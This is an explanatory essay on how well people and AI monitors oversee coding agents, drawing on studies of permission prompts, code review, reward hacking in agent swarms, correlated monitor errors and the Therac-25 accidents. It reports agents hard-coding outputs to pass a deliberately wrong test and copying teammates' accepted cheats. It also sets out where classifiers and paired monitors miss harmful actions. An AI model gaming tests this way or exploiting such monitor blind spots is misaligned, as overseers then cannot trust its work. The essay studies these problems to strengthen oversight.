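Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show that they approve carelessly, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people engage when a question gives them something to think about. But a user can reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the comparison does not measure how alert people are to danger.

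To test whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

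An automatic check that Anthropic ran on the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It let through six that the testers had refused, so combining the check with the testers would have blocked 943, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Someone with a live customer database might check more carefully, but might also be in more of a hurry. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it reports that business customers who adopt the automatic check produce about 25% more code changes. Still, even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

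The automatic check is called auto mode. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it replaces the prompts. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without any check, since neither is likely to do lasting damage. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick decision, erring towards blocking, then reconsiders any action it flagged by reasoning step by step. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return.

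In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not realise that this could mean overwriting the project's history. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

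Few users seem to be that careful. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so for many people the alternative to auto mode is no check. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

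### A company that doubled its output

Programmers also review finished work. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and a colleague normally reads it before it goes in. The reviewer sees more than a one-line command and usually has more time, so one might expect better results.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

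| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers seem to have kept up their careful work at its old rate and handled nearly all the extra load by clicking approve. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. With 3.1 times as many pull requests overall, the number that received a written human comment must have risen by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

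A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. The researchers estimate that developers made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Reverts therefore did not become a larger share of the work, and across the company their share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged. This is evidence against the idea that less human review quickly leads to worse software. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people used to catch, or much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary.

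He and colleagues give several reasons to treat reverts as a coarse measure of quality. Revert counts leave out faults that nobody undoes, outages, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company may also have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-written. Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but leave open whether it declined slowly.

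A company's totals also give little information about how a single reviewer changes with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects, 11,429 reviews in all. They divided each person's reviews into ten groups in chronological order. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

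Approval of agents' changes may have risen because the agents got better at programming. Their makers updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, but this would also happen if agents improved and reviewers noticed. Even at the end of the study, people approved fewer than half of the agents' changes, compared with 97% of permission prompts.

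Whether code gets reviewed also seems to depend on who produces it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it. For a group the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents cannot explain all of the shortfall.

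### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising agents wears away the abilities needed to supervise them. They argue that this damage goes deeper than tiredness, from which a reviewer can recover over a weekend.

Their argument starts with the two jobs of an agent's user, getting the work done and guarding against the agent's mistakes. To catch those mistakes, the user has to understand the task, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. People gain that understanding mostly by doing the work, which the agent now does. As their knowledge fades, they rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as a fluent explanation or a program that passes its tests, and they approve more easily.

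Mitchell and colleagues add that companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training could favour systems that produce such plans, which would make careless approval even easier. They present this loop as a possibility and do not document a case of it. There is more evidence for the earlier steps, although much of it comes from people who used AI to write or make decisions, not from people who supervised agents for months.

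In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described most of what now troubles users of coding agents. Designers automate a plant because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, and by then the operator has had hardly any practice.

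Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

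The half-hour limit concerns people waiting for a rare signal, so it applies more to an employee watching an agent's log or a safety driver in a self-driving car than to a programmer who must answer a question every few minutes. The point about skill applies very well to the programmer. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. Similarly, most people who review agents' code today learned by writing code themselves.

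Bainbridge's paper also supports Nvidia's case for a monitor that acts in milliseconds. The paper calls for a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, whatever it costs. It also says that a plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, a conclusion Nvidia does not draw.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that an explanation can be wrong, and that people who trust the agent may not examine it closely. Better explanations also do not give reviewers more time.

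### Following a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School study by Shaw and Nave (2026), shows how readily people adopt an answer from a machine. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

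In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others.

| Situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

A helpful chatbot added about 25 percentage points, and a faulty one took away about 14. Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two percentages, was 0.81 between the two chatbot conditions. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. People with access to the chatbot were also almost 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although it was wrong about half the time.

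When people consulted the faulty chatbot, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer alone. The loss of 14 points is a fairer measure of it. The participants were asking for help with puzzles and had no duty to supervise anything, so the study supports the claim that people accept fluent wrong answers but does not show how often a trained reviewer would.

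### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

An invented example shows how much reviewers' attention matters to a company that also has a watchdog chip. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a day and ten are harmful, of which four are boundary crossings and six are errors within permission. Spending 30 seconds reading each action would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people.

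Instead, the company picks out 200 consequential actions and has people review each for five minutes, which takes about 17 hours. The 200 include five of the six errors, and the reviewers catch 80% of those, or four.

| Safeguard | Crossings let through | Errors let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Review alone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chip and review | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chip and tired reviewers, who catch 20% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

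The example assumes that the policy covers all four crossings and that the chip stops every one, while people are too slow to stop any. It also assumes that reviewers see the errors in time to prevent or undo them, that all ten harms are equally bad, and that stopping a harmless action does no damage. The last two assumptions are unrealistic. The one error missing from the list of 200 could be the most harmful of the ten.

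With the chip in place, the number of errors prevented depends on how many are on the list and what share of those the reviewers catch. If the company picked its 200 actions at random, the list would contain an average of 0.12 errors, and almost six would get through however alert the reviewers were. If it picked well but the reviewers were exhausted, five would get through, and the company would be paying for 17 hours of work a day to prevent one error.

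The chip alone and review alone tie only because of the invented split of four crossings and six errors. With eight crossings and two errors, the chip would look far better.

Reading everything would catch more errors than the shorter list only if people spotted more than two-thirds of them at 30 seconds per prompt. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the commands planted in their prompts. At that rate, people would catch fewer than one of the six errors, on average, in 83 hours of reading. The 20% figure for tired reviewers is therefore not especially pessimistic, although reviewers should catch more when they spend five minutes on a consequential action than when they glance at a prompt.

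### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest change is to ask less often. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" gave permission only within a specific boundary, instead of the usual unrestricted use of the tool. People who click it just to dismiss the prompt then grant less access. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, which also suggests that long runs of prompts do harm. But even early on, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fewer prompts will not be enough if the remaining ones are just as uninformative.

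Selecting actions by their consequences goes further, because it also gives people a reason to read the prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he switches back to checking each action himself, because the work affects other teams. Kai is one satisfied customer in a vendor's article, so his example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works. In the invented example, selection raises the frequency of errors among the actions people check from six in 10,000 to one in 40, which should make it easier to stay alert.

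It is hard to know in advance which actions will be consequential. Before Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, probably no one would have listed submitting a form on a public website as one of them. Harm can also build up over several steps that are each allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen for such cases that links a request to the earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

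A company can plant test cases to check whether its reviewers are still reading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that this method can expose a failure that doesn't show up in approval rates, but it requires a fair number of cases. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

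Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. With agents, a little less trust might be welcome, but reviewers who expect planted errors may look for those and miss the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against the people it was meant to support.

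The best experimental evidence for giving reviewers time and a reason to object comes from Shaw and Nave. When people had no chatbot for a puzzle, they answered correctly 46.9% of the time without a time limit and 32.6% of the time under a 30-second limit. In another experiment, some participants were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, but still followed most of them. Reviewers at work also rarely learn so quickly whether they were right.

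There is less direct evidence for giving reviewers the authority to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers should not benefit from the output they review, and that employers should drop targets that discourage scrutiny. The company that He and colleagues studied measured success by merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held one up was working against the target. There seems to be no experiment measuring how much more often people stop an agent when their employer has promised not to penalise them for it.

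Protected review time also has to be spread across enough people. The invented company needs about 17 hours of review a day, which two people could just about provide if they did nothing else, but Bainbridge thought nobody could do that sort of job well. If four people shared the work, each would review for a little over four hours and could spend the rest of the day programming without an agent. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, so that they would still know how to run the plant when they had to.

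## AI systems that check other AI systems

Four people can review the consequential part of 10,000 actions a day, but they could not do it for 10,000 actions a second. Emre Kazim makes the strongest argument against relying on people, which is based on this problem of speed, in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). He writes that AI systems make millions of decisions a second in areas such as fraud detection and trading, and that the record of one complicated job can be too long for anyone to interpret. By the time a person reviews a failure at that speed, the damage has happened. Kazim therefore wants AI to do the monitoring, while people write the rules, decide when a system must stop or ask for help, and take responsibility for the consequences.

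Kazim is co-founder and co-chief executive of Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance, and his article contains no measurements of how well one AI system catches another's mistakes. He does answer the objection that using AI to check AI is like trusting the police to govern themselves. In his design, a separate system monitors each AI system under rules that people wrote, and every action is logged and reversible. Making every action reversible would be hard. If a detective had read Claude's false murder tip, for example, Anthropic could not have given back the time spent on it.

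AI developers have largely adopted the monitoring part of this already. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they run internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. It had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Metz, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the agents solved it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for a total of about 880,000 hours. A person watching one agent at a time for 2,000 hours a year would need about 440 years to watch all of that work.

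Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College who has co-written a book on agents, agrees with Kazim that nobody can follow this but, unlike Kazim, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that governments should outlaw large swarms. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that even a group of people would fail with more. He doesn't explain where the figure comes from. One plausible reason extra supervisors might not help is that each would see only their own few agents, and nobody would see what passed between the groups.

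Davenport cites researchers at Google DeepMind who are counting on agents to monitor each other, but who admit that how to do this is an important unsolved problem. He would rather rely on people and keep the number of agents small enough for them to monitor.

The Navier–Stokes proof is an awkward example for Davenport. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a version of the proof that Lean can check, so mathematicians could check the result without following any of the agents. A ban on swarms would have deprived them of that result. Davenport also raises the possibility that the agents had seen data belonging to a human researcher who was close to a solution. OpenAI said it couldn't rule this out, and Lean can't settle it. That requires finding out what the agents read, which is much harder with 10,000 of them.

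A ban would also need to define "swarm". A company could split 10,000 agents into 1,250 teams of eight, each with its own supervisor, and let every team use the same code library. Whether that is a sensible way to obey the law depends on what the teams can pass to each other through the library.

### A test that no honest program can pass

For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 preregistered experiments, writing down his design and predictions for each before running it. The experiments used six leading models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The total of 20,111 agents is slightly inflated because it counts an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

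Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong. Suppose the program must add two numbers, and a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. Every correct program fails that test. An honest agent submits a correct program anyway, or stops and reports the bad test. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The instructions explicitly forbade it, but a sandbox would not have blocked it, because the agent had permission to edit the file it was writing in.

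In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because one test was wrong, the program accepted the cheating submissions and rejected the correct ones.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, a third cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when he gave them that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when he removed it from their instructions.

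Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose records held only honest work. Part of this gap could arise because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat also tempts its teammates, so Vaid also controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
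| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the bad test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, so copying such cheats isn't inevitable. It would be rash to credit the developer, though, because Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

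All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. He also owns part of a start-up that builds simulations of companies staffed by many agents. However, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that nobody planted and that spread to other agents through a shared library of accepted proofs.

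The OpenAI message board is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have been unusually easy to persuade. A controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides which agents see the cheat.

### What 256 agents did with one cheater

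To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

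The spread depended heavily on the problem. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Teammates' honest failures also played a part. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

These results complicate Davenport's proposal to limit team size, because size alone had very little effect on cheating. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 in teams of 256 did. But an accepted cheat could spread even in a team of four, well under his limit. A person might notice it sooner in a team that small, though the limit would not prevent it. Barring agents from reading each other's work until somebody has checked it properly would address the problem more directly than limiting team size.

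### Why rejecting a cheat came too late

The natural remedy is a checker that rejects cheats. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". Adding a line under the accepted cheat about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%.

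This is probably because the record gives an agent a method as well as permission. It shows that correct code always fails the bad test, and it includes code that passes. A label can remove the permission, but the agent has still seen the method.

This is bad news for human review, because a reviewer who overturns an acceptance the next morning is in roughly the same position as the audit line. Warnings from honest agents showed the same pattern. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, but 82% cheated if the record already marked it as accepted. Placing an honest agent's note in the record, above that agent's code, made almost no difference.

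Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents cannot write code just to satisfy them. For work that tests cannot judge, the equivalent would be to withhold it from other agents until a person approves it. Waiting for approval would reduce the speed that was the reason for using a swarm.

Replacing agents that have seen a cheat may also help. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

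### A reviewer that caught 171 cheats out of 172

Most of the agents in these experiments were teammates with the same task and the same bad test to pass, so the cheat was useful to them. A dedicated monitor has a different job and no test to pass, so the 94% figure is not an estimate of how often a monitor would tolerate cheating.

In a much closer test, Vaid had gpt-5.6-luna read each submission and decide whether to accept it. It approved one cheat in 172. The workers ran on the same model, which often cheated when writing code but recognised cheating almost every time when reviewing it. This is good evidence for Kazim's position, at least where the cheating is visible in a few lines of code.

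The workers then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with the reviewer's rejection beside it, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. The reviewer would presumably have rejected almost all of those attempts too, so the check may still have been useful. But in a large swarm, even a low miss rate would let some cheats through. If 10,000 agents cheated at the same rate, they would make about 3,400 attempts, and a reviewer that passes one cheat in 172 would accept about 20. Each accepted cheat would go into the record with the label whose entries agents copied most.

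Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. Sentry can cut off the agent that wrote a cheat, but the text would stay where other agents can read it. The experiment also doesn't show whether a monitor becomes more lenient after reading many accepted cheats, which would be worth knowing before putting one in charge of a long-running team.

The study relied on AI to check AI. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others without knowing which group each agent belonged to. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct. After a revision, at least 99.4% were correct in the next six experiments.

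### Two monitors that miss the same things

If one monitor misses a few cases, a company can add another. How much that helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes.

Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions, and an action gets through only if both miss it. Of 1,000 harmful actions, the first monitor misses 100. If the second monitor's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of all harmful actions get through. If both fail on exactly the same cases, the second misses all 100, and 10% get through, the same as with one monitor.

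The misses of two real monitors usually fall between independence and complete overlap. If each monitor misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). This equals p² when the misses are independent (ρ = 0) and p when they overlap completely (ρ = 1).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among AI judges. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses 400 times. The judges were 91–93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With that correlation, the two monitors in the example would both miss about 6% of harmful actions instead of 1%. The 6% figure is only illustrative, because choosing the better response is a different task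 from spotting a harmful action.

Using a second monitor from another company may not help much. Among six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found that pairs from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs from the same company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models than with each other, but the small models made more errors. A mixed panel of 11 judges voted correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

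Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

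Majority voting can discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

This suggests that a monitoring system should hold an action whenever any monitor objects, until a person has looked at it. That would hold up many actions. In Kohli's test, which deliberately included many ambiguous items, the nine judges agreed unanimously on only 319 of 1,000, so a person would have had to settle the other 681. About 29 of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, and reviewers would have seen those only if they had also sampled cases on which every judge agreed.

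### Where independence comes from

Kazim asks for monitors that are separate from the systems they watch. Putting a monitor on a separate chip protects it from tampering but doesn't prevent mistakes that both models would make. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may well share its misconceptions, although the reviewer of the 172 cheats shows that a change of role can sometimes be enough to avoid this.

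People's mistakes aren't automatically independent of a monitor's either. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers had refused only six of the 116 that the automatic check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16. The numbers are small, but some commands probably looked harmless enough to get past both. A person who sees the monitor's verdict first is likely to be even less independent, so reviewers should write down their own judgement before seeing it.

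The best way to make checkers' errors independent is probably to give them different evidence. Two models that read the same false invoice for chairs may both accept it, whereas a warehouse worker can look for the chairs. Pairing a monitor that checks network connections with one that reads the agent's reasoning has some of the same advantage over using two monitors that read the same text.

Monitors that rely on the same evidence can also get worse at the same time. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

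A company can measure how often its monitors miss the same harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find these shared mistakes. For instance, the company could plant 200 harmful actions in a safe copy of its system and count how many get past both monitors. If each monitor misses 20 and their errors are independent, about two actions should get past both. If 12 do, the second monitor adds much less protection than its own score suggests, and the people responsible for the consequences need to know that before they decide how many agents to run. The planted actions have to resemble the harm the company is worried about, so someone who knows the business should choose them.

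## Therac-25 and the Uber test car: accidents after automatic protection was removed

A second monitor adds protection only if it catches what the first one misses. The maker of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed such a check in the 1980s, and Uber did the same with a self-driving test car that killed a woman in 2018. Both companies relied instead on their software and a human operator. The operators did not prevent the deaths, which is evidence against the view that people are the real safeguard against automated machines.

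### The same fault in two machines

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine is known to have given six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

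To make X-rays, the Therac-25 fired an electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays. The filter absorbed so much that the electron beam had to be about 100 times as strong as in electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. The great danger was that the machine would fire the beam at the strength used for X-rays while the turntable was in the wrong position, with nothing to weaken it before it reached the patient.

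An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits that kept the beam off if something was wrong. Its computer only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, gave the software much of the responsibility for safety, and chose not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's protective hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from an older machine's code.

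In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, which now showed the right prescription. But the software had already begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and it missed any correction started and finished within that time. Another part of the program detected the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position. The patient should have received 180 rads. He received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, based on later simulations, and died five months later.

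The Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever new students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways, and that the protective circuits were keeping the beam from turning on.

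The same software fault that blew fuses on the Therac-20, which had independent hardware interlocks, killed patients on the Therac-25, which did not. Accidents rarely allow such a close comparison, and operator vigilance does not explain the difference in outcomes. This is strong evidence for Nvidia's view that a safeguard should not depend on the software it guards.

The Therac-20's circuits also hid the fault. Nobody traced the blown fuses to the software until patients had died on the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing, including use in the field, had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. If the machines in the field had interlocks, their lack of accidents could not have shown that the software was safe.

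A company with a watchdog chip could make the same mistake. Suppose Sentry quarantines the supplier agent twice a month, and staff restart it each time without investigating the cause. After a year without a bad payment, the company moves the agent to a cheaper server that has no BlueField-4, even though the chip was partly responsible for the agent's good record.

### Forty malfunctions a day

When the Therac-25 detected a problem, it could suspend the treatment, which required a complete reset, or pause it, which let the operator press the P key to proceed, up to five times. Pressing the key was a form of human approval, and operators grew fatigued by it, as users do with a coding agent's permission prompts. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual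 didn't explain. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them. Her training had also mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

In Tyler the screen showed "Malfunction 54", a pause, and a dose of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested. The operator pressed P, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to find help. Neither the video nor the audio link to the treatment room was working that day, so she only learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

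A more careful operator might well have done the same. The concentrated beam had overloaded the chambers that measured the dose, so their reading was far too low. An operator who believes that a patient has received 3% of a treatment has good reason to continue it. Leveson and Turner conclude that a company cannot leave verification to operators without giving them a way to detect errors. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts, but they could at least read those commands.

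An automatic monitor needs measurements that stay accurate during the failure it is supposed to catch. The Therac-25 had a dose monitor, but an overdose overloaded its ion chambers. The displayed dose was then too low, which gave the operator a reason to fire the beam again.

### What the hospitals reported

The patients were best able to detect the overdoses. The first patient to be overdosed, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. AECL told hospitals much the same thing.

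| Date | What the hospital reported or asked | How AECL responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | A physicist in Marietta asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it | Its engineers said it could not |
| July 1985 | A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had an apparent radiation injury | It suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed a huge gain in safety |
| January 1986 | A patient in Yakima, Washington, had striped burns | It sent two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible |
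| March 1986 | The first patient in Tyler felt a shock and intense heat | Its engineers said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | A second patient in Tyler felt "fire" on his face | It reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |

AECL also told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then AECL had investigated the injury in Hamilton, and the patient in Marietta had sued. The staff in Yakima believed the company partly because it had said that its new switch design made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. AECL had never managed to reproduce the switch failure, so it had calculated the effect of fixing a fault that may not have caused the Hamilton accident.

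Radiation injuries develop slowly, which made the denials more plausible. Doctors in Marietta first attributed the patient's red skin to her disease or to a normal reaction to treatment, and kept sending her back to the machine. In Yakima, tissue under the patient's skin did not die until six to eight months after the overdose.

After the first accident in Tyler, the hospital took the machine out of use. AECL's engineers tested it for a day, and an outside firm looked for electrical faults. Neither found a fault, and the hospital began treating patients again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator corrected the same typing mistake, and the second patient received the overdose that killed him within three weeks. Like OpenAI when it restarted in July 2026, the hospital had resumed treatment before the people involved understood the problem.

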